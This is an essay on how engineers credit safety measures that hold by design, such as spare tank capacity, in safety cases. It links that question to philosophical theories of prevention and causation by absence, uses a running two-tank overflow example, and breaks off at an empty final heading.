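# Crediting safety measures that hold by design for the absence of harm

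## What is a safety measure that holds by design, and what does it mean to credit it?

A safety measure holds by design when the shape of a system, a law of nature or arithmetic rules out a harm, so nothing has to detect or respond to danger. Engineers generally prefer such measures to alarms and procedures. They also have to state how much each measure contributes, because that determines how many other safeguards a plant needs. Philosophers ask whether something that never acts, and could not have failed, can cause or explain the absence of harm.

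A supply tank holds 8 cubic metres of a flammable liquid, and a pump moves the liquid into an empty receiving tank with a capacity of 10. A normal transfer is 5 cubic metres. If the pump sticks on, an alarm should stop it. If the alarm fails too, the pump drains the supply tank, but the receiving tank still has room for 2 more cubic metres. The receiving tank has never overflowed in all the years the plant has run. An engineer recording why the risk of overflow is low could cite the alarm, the sizes of the tanks, or the possibility that the pump has never stuck on.

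### Safety cases and credit

*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses the chemical industry's definition of a hazard as "an inherent physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential for causing harm". By that definition, the hazard in the example is the flammability of the liquid. An overflow is a hazardous event, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper that applies general safety engineering to AI, defines as an event that can cause harm. The paper defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it puts eliminating hazards ahead of reducing risk. The two tanks fall somewhere between those two steps, because they prevent an overflow but the liquid is still flammable and could spill from a cracked pipe. Replacing the liquid with water would be inherent safety in the strict sense, which means removing the hazard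 itself through a basic design choice.

Engineers set out their reasons in a safety case. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines this as written evidence that adds up to a valid and convincing case for treating a system as safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance uses nearly the same words but starts from the argument rather than the evidence (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim. The claim is a statement that someone can judge true or false, such as "the receiver does not overflow during a transfer". The evidence consists of facts, assumptions, or smaller claims with arguments of their own.

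Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative arguments, and the tanks could have one of each. The deterministic argument subtracts one measured volume from the other, given that the receiver is empty. The probabilistic argument uses the failure records of the pump and the alarm to estimate a low probability of failure. A qualitative argument might cite the operators' training. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks these types in a "general order of merit" with deterministic arguments at the top. That ranking concerns the form of the argument, and subtracting wrong measurements still gives a wrong answer. Bishop and Bloomfield note that a claim can also rest on two or more independent arguments, which can make it more robust because it can survive a flaw in one of them.

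To credit a measure is to count it in the safety case as a reason why the risk is low, so the engineer requires less of other measures. A common way to do this in the chemical industry is layer of protection analysis. In the steps set out by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the analyst chooses an accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it occurs, combines that frequency with each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, and uses the result to decide whether another safeguard is needed. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed.

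Suppose the plant makes one transfer a week and the pump sticks on one time in a hundred. That puts 0.52 demands a year on the alarm. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, lets a plant claim a probability of failure on demand no lower than 0.1 for an ordinary alarm. To claim a lower one, the plant must show that the alarm meets a formal standard. At 0.1, if the receiver had no spare room, the plant could expect 0.052 overflows a year, or about one every 19 years. Once the engineer credits the spare room, the expected number is zero, with or without the alarm. The plant's manager may then reasonably ask why anyone still pays to test the alarm.

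### What has to go right

The alarm is an active measure because it must detect something and act. The Buncefield guidance divides an alarm function into a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, an operator, and a final element such as a valve or pump switch. The operator has to observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out in time. The response can come too late even if every part works. In one worked example, a large tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour and an automatic trip needs two minutes to stop the flow. Another 40 cubic metres come in during those two minutes, so the trip has to be set at least 8 centimetres below the level at which the tank overfills.

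A passive measure, such as an overflow pipe that leads to a catch basin, works without power, signals or human action. Hendershot writes that passive devices "function simply because they exist", and the example given is a vessel built for 200 pounds per square inch around a reaction that can reach 120 at worst. But the pipe must also be clear and wide enough, and the vessel must not have corroded. A contribution to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *Design Features to Achieve Defence in Depth* (2009) lists dust, flooding and rodent nests among the things that could block the air channels of a passive reactor cooling system. Nuclear agencies' official definitions of "passive" do not require that a device be unable to fail.

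The spare room in the receiver is a constraint, a feature that makes the harmful outcome impossible as long as stated conditions hold. No part of it has to work during the transfer. It holds only if the tanks have the volumes on the drawings, the receiver starts empty, nobody tops up the supply tank while the pump is running, and no second pipe feeds the receiver. A constraint is lost when somebody changes one of its conditions, often for an unrelated reason, rather than by breaking down as an alarm does.

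Writing in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Hendershot describes these categories as regions of a spectrum and notes that people may disagree about whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safer or passive. Hendershot thinks the label is unimportant if the design is appropriate. That seems right for choosing a reactor, but the label matters a good deal for assigning credit, because a passive measure enters the calculation as a small number and a constraint enters it as zero, which makes the whole product zero.

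It also matters whether the limit is set by the equipment or by a rule. If a supply tank holds 20 cubic metres and an instruction says never to put more than 8 in it, the subtraction gives the same result, but one careless delivery defeats the limit. In a discussion of Buncefield, the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2025) says that holding less fuel in unchanged tanks would count as an administrative control, since the tanks' capacity stays the same. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) quotes a definition from the Center for Chemical Process Safety that requires a reduction in hazard to be "permanent and inseparable" from the process. A supply tank built to hold 8 cubic metres comes close to meeting that requirement, but the empty receiver does not, since it is empty only because somebody emptied it.

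The two-tank argument depends on a supply that runs out, and Buncefield had no such constraint. A pipeline fed the tank that overflowed, and the Bulletin points out that the pipeline's flow rate determined the release. Some 300 tonnes of petrol escaped before the vapour ignited.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes the closest real counterpart to the two tanks, a tank that normally runs so low that a typical batch could not overfill it. The guidance does not count this spare room as a protection layer. A protection layer must be effective, independent and auditable, and to be effective it must detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time, none of which spare room does. The analyst instead treats it as an "enabling condition", a factor that is neither a failure nor a safeguard but must be present before a failure can lead to an overflow, and expresses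 it as a probability. The guidance advises caution about taking too much credit for it, because batch sizes and operating levels can change in ordinary business without anyone noticing that the safety analysis relied on them.

A permanent design feature is treated differently again. The guidance doesn't cover a tank whose overflow arrangement prevents a vapour cloud from forming, so no one analyses that explosion and the arrangement never appears in a list of credited layers. An engineer who looked only at that list would find the alarm but neither of the features that make the accident less likely or impossible.

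### Three strengths of "cannot"

The sentence "the receiver cannot overflow" combines three statements, and they are not equally secure.

It is a mathematical fact that 8 is less than 10. No event could make it false, but it contains no information about tanks.

The laws of nature prevent 8 cubic metres of liquid from becoming 10 as it moves through a pipe. Pumping does not create liquid, and the liquid would have to expand by a quarter to fill the receiver, far more than warm weather could cause. This holds in every plant on Earth, though one can describe a world with other laws in which it would not.

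The claim that no more than 8 cubic metres will enter an empty 10-cubic-metre receiver is true only given the design and its conditions. If the receiver still holds 2 cubic metres from the previous job, a stuck pump will fill it to the brim, and if it holds 3, 1 cubic metre will overflow.

The full claim is only as strong as the statement about the design and its conditions. People can easily forget this because they remember and repeat the arithmetic, and its certainty seems to spread to the rest of the claim. In Bishop and Bloomfield's account of deterministic argument, the rules deliver a true or false claim "given some initial assumptions". An assessor of the two tanks should spend very little time on the subtraction and a great deal on how anyone knows that the receiver is empty.

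### What would have happened otherwise

A natural test of whether a measure deserves credit is to ask what would have happened without it. The test relies on what philosophers call counterfactual dependence, where one thing depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different. Theories that explain causation this way became popular after David Lewis published one in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

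The counterfactuals used in this test must be causal, and Dmitri Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* gives two minimum requirements for that. First, a counterfactual must relate distinct events. This excludes "if the liquid had not stayed in the tank, it would have overflowed", because both halves describe the same event. Second, it must not backtrack, which means it must not depend on inferring what would have led up to the imagined change. For example, someone who imagines the alarm failing should not add that a power cut must have disabled it and would have stopped the pump as well.

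A structural-equation model makes the test precise. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2022) describes such a model as a list of values, which records what happened, and a set of equations, which state how some of those values depend on others. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set a variable to a new value, keep the other independent variables as they were, and use the equations to calculate the rest.

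For the tanks, let P be 1 if the pump sticks on and 0 if it does not. Let F be 1 if the alarm fails to stop the pump when needed, and N be 1 if the receiver has no room for everything the pump could deliver. Let O be 1 if there is an overflow. Then

O = P × F × N

An overflow occurs only if all three variables on the right are 1. In the plant as built, N is always 0. The table shows three kinds of transfer and what happens to O when one variable changes and the others stay the same.

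| Transfer | P | F | N | O | O if only F changes | O if only N changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump stops normally, alarm in order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump sticks, alarm works | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump sticks, alarm fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing a single safeguard produces an overflow only in the last row, where that safeguard is the room in the receiver. In the middle row, neither the alarm nor the room passes the test alone, although removing both would flood the floor. On a normal day, the pump stops by itself, so even removing both would not produce an overflow. The model treats "no overflow" as a value like any other, but theories of prevention disagree about whether an event that never happened can have a cause.

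The variable N can also become 1 in more than one way. Let s be the amount in the supply tank and r the amount already in the receiver, both in cubic metres. N is 1 when s + r is greater than 10. If s is 8, raising r from 0 to 3 brings the total to 11, and N becomes 1. So "what if there had been no room?" makes sense as a question about leftover liquid or a larger supply tank. The model can't represent it as a question about the arithmetic, because no value of s or r makes 8 greater than 10.

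A modeller could also leave N out and treat the sizes of the tanks as fixed background. The equation for this plant would then be O = 0, and no change to the pump or the alarm would affect O. In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl accept that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one thing caused another. They regard this as a merit because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the situation. The choice of model matters in a safety case because an engineer who treats the tank sizes as background gives them no credit, and may not think to protect them when somebody proposes a larger supply tank.

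### The difficulty

Crediting the spare room is difficult for two reasons. The receiver has never overflowed, so there is no harmful outcome to compare with the safe one. Any statement about what would have happened without the room comes from a model such as the one above, and is only as reliable as the model's equations. The alarm has the same problem if the pump has never stuck, but engineers can test it by simulating a high level and seeing whether the pump stops. If it stops in 90 tests out of 100, they have an estimate of the alarm's probability of failure on demand, and 10 cases that show what happens without a working alarm.

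The constraint cannot be tested that way, because it was present in every transfer the plant ever made. An engineer could run the pump until the supply tank was dry and see that the receiver did not overflow. That would be a useful check on the tanks' measurements, but it would not produce a case in which the constraint was missing. An accident would not straightforwardly produce one either. If the receiver had held 3 cubic metres on a day when the pump stuck and the alarm failed, 1 cubic metre would have spilled, and the investigators would have had to decide whether the constraint had failed or had been absent.

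## Can anything be the cause of an event that did not happen?

A spark can cause a fire, which is an event with a time and a place. The absence of an overflow is not an event, yet people readily say that an alarm prevented an overflow or caused there to be none. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements describe causation or only something that resembles it.

Their positions are easiest to compare if the two tanks have only one safeguard, because the outcome doesn't depend on either of two safeguards when each would have been enough alone. Suppose the receiver still holds 3 cubic metres from the previous job, so that emptying the supply tank into it would spill 1 cubic metre. The pump sticks on, the alarm shuts a valve in the pipe when the receiver holds 9 cubic metres, and nothing spills. Did the alarm cause there to be no overflow?

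### When dependence is enough

The simplest counterfactual theory, which Hitchcock (2007) takes as a starting point in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, equates causation with counterfactual dependence. David Lewis's theory, as Woodward explains in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, treats dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary, because a chain of dependences is also enough. The alarm seems to qualify as a cause under both theories, because the receiver would have overflowed if the alarm had not shut the valve.

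That answers the question only if a theory about events also covers things that do not happen. According to Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Lewis's 1986 version did not. By the time of *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis had accepted that absences can be causes, as when a lack of food causes hunger, and effects, as when a vaccination prevents a disease. He still denied that absences are things, calling them "bogus entities", but held that the proposition that no event of a certain kind occurred can be true, and that its truth can depend on what else happened. For example, "There was no overflow" is true, and it would have been false if the alarm had failed. In *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, Bernstein infers that causation, for Lewis, is sometimes not a relation, because a relation needs two things to relate.

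The same paper replaces yes-or-no dependence with what Lewis calls influence. One event influences another if changing how, when or whether the first happens would change how, when or whether the second happens. Prevention fits this definition only loosely, because two absences cannot differ slightly in detail. If the alarm had shut the valve at 8.5 or 9.5 cubic metres instead of 9, the floor would still have stayed dry. Only a delay that let the total pass 10 would have led to a spill, and the size of the spill would have depended on the length of the delay. That is still some influence, so Lewis can say that the alarm caused the absence of a spill.

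### Whether a cause must reach its effect

Dowe answers no, starting from a different theory of causation, which he developed with Wesley Salmon. In this theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum. A causal interaction happens when two such paths meet and the objects exchange a conserved quantity. A thrown rock causes a window to break because it carries momentum from the hand to the glass, but nothing can carry momentum to an overflow that does not happen.

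Dowe nevertheless gives a definition of prevention. A prevented B if A occurred, B did not, and some further event x occurred such that

- A interacted causally with the process that x set going, and
- x would have caused B if A had not occurred.

For the tanks, A is the closing of the valve, x is the pump sticking on, and B is the overflow. The valve meets the moving liquid and takes away its momentum, which satisfies the first condition. If the valve had stayed open, the pump would have pushed liquid over the rim by an ordinary physical process, which satisfies the second. So the alarm prevented the overflow.

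Dowe denies that this makes the alarm a cause of the absence. The interaction is real, but it connects only the valve and the liquid. The rest of the definition is about a causal process that did not finish. Dowe calls the result quasi-causation, "essentially the mere possibility of genuine causation".

Under a companion definition, which covers prevention by omission, not throwing a rock quasi-causes a window not to break if a throw would have broken it. In the original plant, where the receiver started empty, the spare room fits this definition better than the main one because empty space does not interact with anything. The omission was the absence of leftover liquid. With the pump stuck and the alarm broken, leftover liquid would have helped to cause an overflow.

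Dowe thinks the difference between causation and quasi-causation matters only in metaphysics. Like causes, quasi-causes raise and lower chances, serve as means to ends, count as evidence and are used in explanations. A manager who wants no overflows has the same reason to buy an alarm whether it would cause their absence or only quasi-cause it.

Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, also holds that absences have neither causes nor effects, but separates causation from causal explanation. Beebee adopts Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, which one can do without naming a cause. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is a true explanation, although no event consists in somebody or other shooting him. Likewise, when Flora stops watering her neighbour's orchids and they die, Beebee counts "the orchids died because Flora failed to water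 them" as true and "Flora's failure caused their death" as false. A listener learns from the explanation that the causal history of the death included no watering by Flora, and that in nearby possibilities where it did, the orchids lived.

On this view an engineer should write "there was no overflow because the alarm shut the valve" and avoid "caused". The view does not fit this case perfectly, because an overflow that never happened has no causal history to give information about. The obvious fix is to explain an event that did happen, the liquid stopping at 9 cubic metres, and add what would have happened if the valve had stayed open. That addition is again a counterfactual, so an engineer who follows Beebee needs the same evidence as one who follows Lewis.

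Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that both camps are right about something. One kind of causation, production, is what people mean when they say that one event generates or brings about another. It is transitive, it runs through an unbroken series of intermediate events, and whether a process counts as causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. The other kind is plain counterfactual dependence. Hall thinks that these features of production conflict with counterfactual dependence, and that the conflict shows there are two concepts. Omissions can cause and be caused in the sense of dependence, but not in the sense of production. The alarm therefore produced the closing of the valve and the stopping of the liquid, but it caused the absence of an overflow only in the sense of dependence.

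Part of the conflict comes from double prevention, in which one thing prevents something that would have prevented an outcome. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) quotes a story by Hall in which an enemy fighter pilot, Newt, is about to receive orders to shoot down a bomber. Newt's plane malfunctions and explodes, and the bomber destroys its target. The bombing depends on the malfunction, yet no chain of events connects the two.

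Jonathan Schaffer used the same structure to argue for the opposite view, that absences can be causes. In a cocked gun, a part called the sear holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, which releases the spring and fires the gun. The trigger only removes something that was preventing the shot, so on a common reading it works through an absence, the sear no longer blocking the spring. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, reports Schaffer's conclusion that anyone who denies that absences can be causes must also deny a vast number of respectable causal claims. One such claim is that a shot to the heart causes death, since it kills by stopping the supply of oxygen to the brain.

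Alarms can work the same way. Suppose an electric current holds the valve open against a spring, and the alarm cuts the current. The valve then closes because the current is absent. If absences cannot take part in causation, the alarm did not even cause the valve to close, and Hall's statement that it produced the closing is also in doubt. Dowe accepts such consequences. On his account, holding someone's head under water is quasi-causation, because it works by keeping oxygen out. He thinks people cannot reliably tell causation from quasi-causation and rarely need to. But it is a serious drawback of a theory of causation if nobody can tell without a wiring diagram whether an alarm caused a valve to close.

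Meadows (2024), in *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated*, argues that views like Beebee's are not yet well enough supported. The dispute has limited effect on safety cases, because every position described here relies on the same counterfactual, that the receiver would have overflowed if the alarm had not acted. The positions differ on whether to call that causation.

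### Too many causes

Anyone who accepts dependence as sufficient for causation must accept a great many causes. In *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, McGrath (2002) describes Barry, who promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either, and it would have lived if he had. If Barry's omission caused the death because the death depended on it, then Carlos's omission caused it too. McGrath presents this as a dilemma in which either omissions cause nothing or they cause far more than common sense allows.

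The same problem arises when the effect is an absence. The receiver would have overflowed if someone had connected a second supply pipe, or if a saboteur had pumped in river water. So the absence of a second pipe and the absence of saboteurs were causes of there being no overflow, just as much as the alarm was. An engineer would dismiss the saboteurs, but the missing pipe is harder to dismiss because the argument from the sizes of the tanks relies on there being only one supply pipe.

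Lewis accepts all these causes and explains why people do not mention them. The absence of nerve gas from the air is keeping everyone alive, but this is rarely worth saying, because a true statement can be irrelevant, misleading or already known to the listener. McGrath replies that this explains why people stay silent about such causes, but people also deny them. If someone asked Alice whether Carlos's not watering the plant was a cause of its death, she would say no and believe it.

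Beebee gives an answer much like Lewis's, but about explanations. She holds that "The orchids died because you didn't water them" is true whichever reader "you" refers to, and that "I attended the seminar because no polar bear attacked me" is also true. Both are bad explanations because they do not help the person who asked. McGrath objects that if Carlos's omission explains the death as truly as Barry's does, Beebee has not shown why people would mistake only Barry's for a cause.

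McGrath's own solution makes causation depend partly on norms. An omission causes an event if the omitted act would have prevented the event and would have been a normal way to prevent it, or if the omission caused something else in this way that led to the event. "Normal" means what is supposed to happen by some standard that applies to the situation, whether or not it usually happens. An unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring, and a habitual liar who promises to water a plant is still supposed to water it, even if nobody who knows him expects him to.

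McGrath's analysis covers only omissions that cause events, so it applies directly when the tank alarm fails and the receiver overflows. The alarm's failure is a cause because the plant installed the alarm to prevent overflows. The failure to build a wall round the pump is not a cause unless some standard called for a wall. The analysis could naturally be extended to successes, so that the alarm caused there to be no overflow because preventing overflows was its job. Oddly, the spare room in the receiver would then count as a cause only once somebody had written down that the receiver must start empty, because without that rule no standard would make the room a normal preventer.

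Beebee thinks results like this rule norms out of any account of what causation is. Two people who disagreed about which side effects a drug company should have foreseen would also disagree about whether its failure to warn caused an illness, and no fact about the world would settle it. Beebee also considers counting an absence as a cause only if the missing event happens in a possible world reasonably close to the actual one. That would exclude the saboteurs and might keep the second pipe, but Beebee rejects it because any limit on the distance would be arbitrary. Engineers routinely set such limits when they decide which accident scenarios are likely enough to analyse, and nobody takes those limits to show where causation stops. This favours treating the choice of which absences to credit as a decision made for a purpose, whatever the right theory of causation is.

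Experiments by Paul Henne and others, which Vaassen cites, support McGrath in one respect, because norms affected which omissions people called causes. Some philosophers infer from such results that an absence can be a cause only if it is abnormal. Vaassen's counterexample is a single-action revolver, in which the shooter cocks the hammer by hand and then pulls the trigger. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, the part that holds the hammer back, out of the way. The fact that the sear is no longer blocking the hammer seems to cause the shot, yet this absence is normal, since the sear is supposed to release the hammer when someone pulls the trigger.

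McGrath's proposal handles this case, because its test is whether the sear's blocking the hammer would have been a normal way to prevent the shot, and it would have been. The blocked hammer is why a cocked gun does not fire when nobody pulls the trigger. The proposal has more trouble with a double-action revolver, in which one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear could have prevented that shot only by malfunctioning, which would not be normal prevention by any evident standard, yet the release of the hammer seems just as much a cause as before. Vaassen allows that someone might amend the proposal or decide that its successes outweigh this problem.

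### What if there was never a threat?

Hitchcock leaves open whether prevention is a kind of causation, but tries to specify how it differs from ordinary causation. The account uses equations like those for the tanks, but also gives each variable a default value and one or more deviant values. The default is the value people would expect if they knew of nothing interfering, and it is usually a state that lasts unless something disturbs it. Death is deviant for someone who was alive this morning, but for Lazarus, who had already died, the default is to stay dead.

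With this addition Hitchcock states a principle of sufficient reason, under which a variable has its default value if all the variables it directly depends on have theirs. A causal network consists of two variables and every variable on the paths between them. It is self-contained if, with everything outside it left as it actually was, each variable in it takes its default value whenever the variables in the network that it directly depends on take theirs. Hitchcock's central claim is that people's judgments of causation closely follow counterfactual dependence within a self-contained network. In a network that is not self-contained, dependence may be "parasitic", meaning that it exists only because of some further process.

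Keep P for the stuck pump and O for the overflow, and let A be 1 if the alarm shuts the valve and 0 if it does not. With 3 cubic metres already in the receiver,

O = P × (1 − A)

and 0 is the default for all three. On the day in question P and A are both 1, so O is 0. To test the network that runs from the alarm to the overflow, set A to its default of 0 and leave P at 1. O becomes 1, which is deviant. The network is therefore not self-contained. The dry floor depends on the alarm, but the dependence is parasitic on the stuck pump. Hitchcock treats a bodyguard who slips an antidote into poisoned coffee in the same way, and deliberately does not rule on whether the bodyguard caused the victim to survive.

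The account does settle the case of the pump. A working alarm responds when the pump sticks, so A is 1 whenever P is. If P goes back to 0, so do A and O, which makes the network from pump to overflow self-contained. O is 0 whether or not the pump sticks, so by Hitchcock's rule the stuck pump did not cause there to be no overflow. That seems obviously right, but not every theory implies it. Lewis holds that causation is transitive. The stuck pump caused the alarm to act, and the alarm caused there to be no overflow, so Lewis would have to count the stuck pump as a cause of that too.

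Now suppose that the pump never stuck. P is 0, and O is 0 whatever the value of A, so O no longer depends on A. The network from alarm to overflow is now self-contained, because nothing outside it would push O to a deviant value. Hitchcock's rule left the question open when there was a threat, but here it implies that the alarm did not cause there to be no overflow. This is bogus prevention, in which a safeguard is in place but there was never a threat for it to stop. The other positions lead to the same conclusion, since Lewis finds no dependence and, under Dowe's main definition, there is no event x for the alarm to interact with.

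If the pump sticks in one transfer out of a hundred, the alarm has nothing to prevent in the other ninety-nine. An engineer who could credit the alarm only when it actually prevented something could not credit it for almost the whole life of the plant, or at all if the pump never stuck.

Hitchcock avoids this result by distinguishing causation in the individual case from token causal structure, the pattern of dependence that the equations describe. People look for individual causes afterwards, when they want to know who or what was responsible, but they need the causal structure to predict outcomes and choose what to change. The equation O = P × (1 − A) holds whether P is 0 or 1. Credit in a safety case is about future transfers, so it requires the equation and an estimate of how often P will be 1, but does not require the alarm to have caused anything yet.

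Hitchcock's definitions have a stranger consequence for the spare room. Suppose the pump sticks and the alarm fails in the plant as built, with an empty receiver. An empty tank stays empty by default, so N, which is 1 when there is too little room, has a default value of 0. When N is 0, O is 0, so the network from room to overflow is self-contained. O also depends on N, since there would have been an overflow if there had been too little room. Under Hitchcock's rule, the room is therefore a cause in the full sense of there being no overflow, whereas the absence of overflow has only a parasitic dependence on an alarm that detected the danger and acted on it.

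This is weak support for crediting constraints. Hitchcock offers the rule as a description of how people are strongly inclined to judge, and few people would call an empty space more of a cause than a working alarm. The definitions work best for tracing deviant outcomes back to deviant sources, and here both the empty space and the dry floor are defaults. Hitchcock also observes that people typically feel no need to explain a default outcome, which may be why nobody in the plant asks why the receiver has not overflowed.

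### When somebody removes the safeguard

If it is hard to say that a safeguard caused the absence of harm, it might seem equally hard to say that removing it caused the harm. Removal is double prevention, because a technician who disables the alarm prevents it from preventing an overflow. Skow argues that only some double prevention is causation, depending on whether the disabled preventer had already started working.

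One technician disconnects the alarm on Monday because it keeps going off for no reason. On Thursday the pump sticks, and the receiver overflows. In a second case, the alarm is connected and shuts the valve when the pump sticks. After the valve has held back the liquid for ten minutes, the technician on duty mistakes the alarm for a false one and opens the valve, and the receiver overflows. Skow calls the first case blocking double prevention, because the technician stopped the alarm before it had begun to prevent anything, and holds that blocking is not causation. In the second case, opening the valve interrupted prevention that was already under way. Skow counts this interrupting double prevention as causation.

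Skow distinguishes a broad and a narrow use of verbs like "preventing". In the broad use, a person driving to the shop for eggs can say "I'm making an omelette" before cracking one, and plant staff would say that the alarm was protecting the tank all week. In the narrow sense, the alarm was not preventing an overflow on Monday, because no overflow was on its way, so Monday's technician did not interrupt any prevention.

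Skow defends the distinction partly by arguing that it sorts familiar examples correctly. Pulling a trigger causes the shot by interrupting the sear, which has been holding back the spring. Pushing away one of two pillars that lean on each other causes the other to fall. Newt had not yet started to stop the bomber, so the malfunction in Newt's plane did not cause the bombing.

The other part is that the standard arguments against double prevention apply only to blocking. One is that causes must connect to their effects through neighbouring events. Monday's technician may have worked in a control room far from the tank, whereas whoever opens the valve acts where the liquid is. Another is that causation is transitive. Suppose a contractor fitting the plant's first alarm makes a wiring error that disables it. Fitting the alarm led to the error, so if the error caused the later overflow, fitting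 the alarm caused it too. Yet the receiver would have overflowed even if the contractor had never come. Skow argues that no one can construct such a case using interrupting double prevention. A third is that absences cannot be links in a causal chain. The alarm's failure to act on Thursday is an absence, but the valve changes when it stops holding back the liquid, and changes are events.

Skow concedes that some of this falls short of proof, and the result for Monday's technician is hard to accept. An investigator would readily list the disconnected alarm among the causes of the overflow. Hall's division can keep both judgments, since the overflow depended on the disconnection even if the disconnection did not produce it. Skow reports James Woodward's suggestion that people call double prevention causation when the dependence is stable, meaning that it would survive many changes in circumstances,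 which would make the difference one of degree. An overflow on Thursday depends on Monday's disconnection only if nobody reconnects the alarm and the pump then sticks. Skow replies with a case in which someone topples a pillar by shoving it, but a second person would have shoved it if the room had been slightly warmer or cooler. The first shove still seems to be a cause, although the dependence is very fragile.

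Skow's line between interrupting prevention and blocking it in advance does not follow the division between active and passive safety measures. A tank wall and an overflow pipe are both passive. The wall holds back liquid all day, so cutting a hole in it interrupts prevention. The pipe does nothing until liquid reaches it, so plugging it in advance only blocks prevention. If causation tracked blame exactly, plugging the pipe would be the lesser offence, and no plant should adopt that rule. Skow finds some support for the distinction in the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, but gives that argument little weight.

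Using up the spare room differs from disconnecting an alarm because the liquid that fills the room physically contributes to the overflow. If a worker leaves 3 cubic metres of liquid in the receiver, and the pump then sticks and the alarm fails, that liquid holds the rest higher, so that some goes over the rim. The worker has removed a safeguard, which sounds like double prevention, but the leftover liquid is in physical contact with what spills. So even Dowe, who denies that the spare room could cause there to be no overflow, can count the liquid that replaced it as a genuine cause of the overflow.

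## Which barrier prevented the harm when either would have been enough?

Suppose the pump in the plant as built sticks and the alarm stops it in time. The spare room in the receiver would have kept the floor dry even if the alarm had failed, so it is not obvious that the alarm prevented anything.

Philosophers call this preemptive prevention and usually illustrate it with a cricket ball. In Michael McDermott's 1995 example, a fielder catches a ball flying towards a window, but a wall behind the fielder would have stopped it anyway. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) cites McDermott's report that most people deny that the catch prevented the window from breaking. If a second fielder replaces the wall, people are more willing to credit the catch. The window would have survived without the catch in both versions, so counterfactual dependence cannot explain why the judgments differ.

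People can also change their minds about the wall. McDermott points out that the ball would have hit the window if neither the fielder nor the wall had been there, so between them they prevented it. When McDermott then asks which one did, the natural answer is the fielder, because the ball never reached the wall. Hitchcock replies that people can be prompted to give the opposite answer by pointing out that the window was never in danger because of the wall, so nothing needed to prevent it from breaking. Hitchcock sees no reason to trust one prompt over the other. In the plant, an alarm engineer would use the first argument, and a manager who wanted to stop paying for alarm tests would use the second.

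### How far-fetched is the backup's failure?

To explain this, John Collins proposed in 2000 that people credit the catch to the extent that they can take seriously the possibility of the ball getting past the backup. A second fielder might easily drop the ball, but it is much less likely to get past a wall. If the window is on the moon, the backup is the Earth's gravity, and hardly anyone would say that the catch saved the window.

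This differs from the usual counterfactual test. On the standard account, which Collins describes in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which its first half holds. The most similar world in which the first fielder misses is one where the backup works, whatever the backup is. Collins proposes also considering less similar worlds, in which the backup fails too, and how different they are from ours.

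Lewis adopted the suggestion in *Causation as Influence* and divided the catch into two steps. First, the catch causes the ball to be absent from the place just beyond the fielder's hand. The second step, from that absence to the unbroken window, is doubtful. The window would break only if the ball were there and either on course to clear the wall or moving fast enough to go through it. Lewis thinks people count these as relevant alternatives in some moods but not in others, and that their verdict on the catch changes accordingly.

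We can treat the alarm the same way. It stops the pump, which certainly keeps more liquid from entering the receiver. But more liquid would have caused an overflow only if the supply tank had held more than 8 cubic metres or the receiver had not been empty. Someone who has just read an incident report about leftover liquid will take the second possibility seriously and credit the alarm, while someone looking at the drawings may not.

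The proposal describes people's judgments well, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for giving credit. One is that it needs a measure of how remote a possibility is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem more generally for Lewis's theory, which has to ignore some changes to a cause as too distant while counting similar changes to another cause. Engineers could use the estimated frequency of leftover liquid as a measure, but Beebee's objection would still apply to any cut-off between "prevented" and "did not prevent".

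The other weakness is that improving the backup takes credit away from the first safeguard without giving it to the backup, so the safest design would leave neither with any credit. A plant that replaced a second alarm with ample spare room would have less reason to say that the first alarm prevented an overflow. It could not say that the room prevented one either, because the alarm stopped the pump before the room was needed.

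Hitchcock concludes that the question has no single answer. Everyone agrees about what would have happened if the fielder had missed, if the wall had been absent, or both. Hitchcock denies that there is a further fact about whether the catch "really" prevented the breakage, or that anyone would need one to explain events, make decisions or assign blame. He holds that there are several causal relations, and that under one of them something is a cause only relative to a stated range of alternatives. In that sense, the alarm prevented an overflow relative to a range that includes leftover liquid, but not relative to one in which the receiver always starts empty.

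This seems the most useful answer for a safety case, because an engineer can write the range down and an assessor can challenge it. It also shows that the alarm complements the manager's drawings by covering the possibilities they leave out.

### A safeguard with nothing to do

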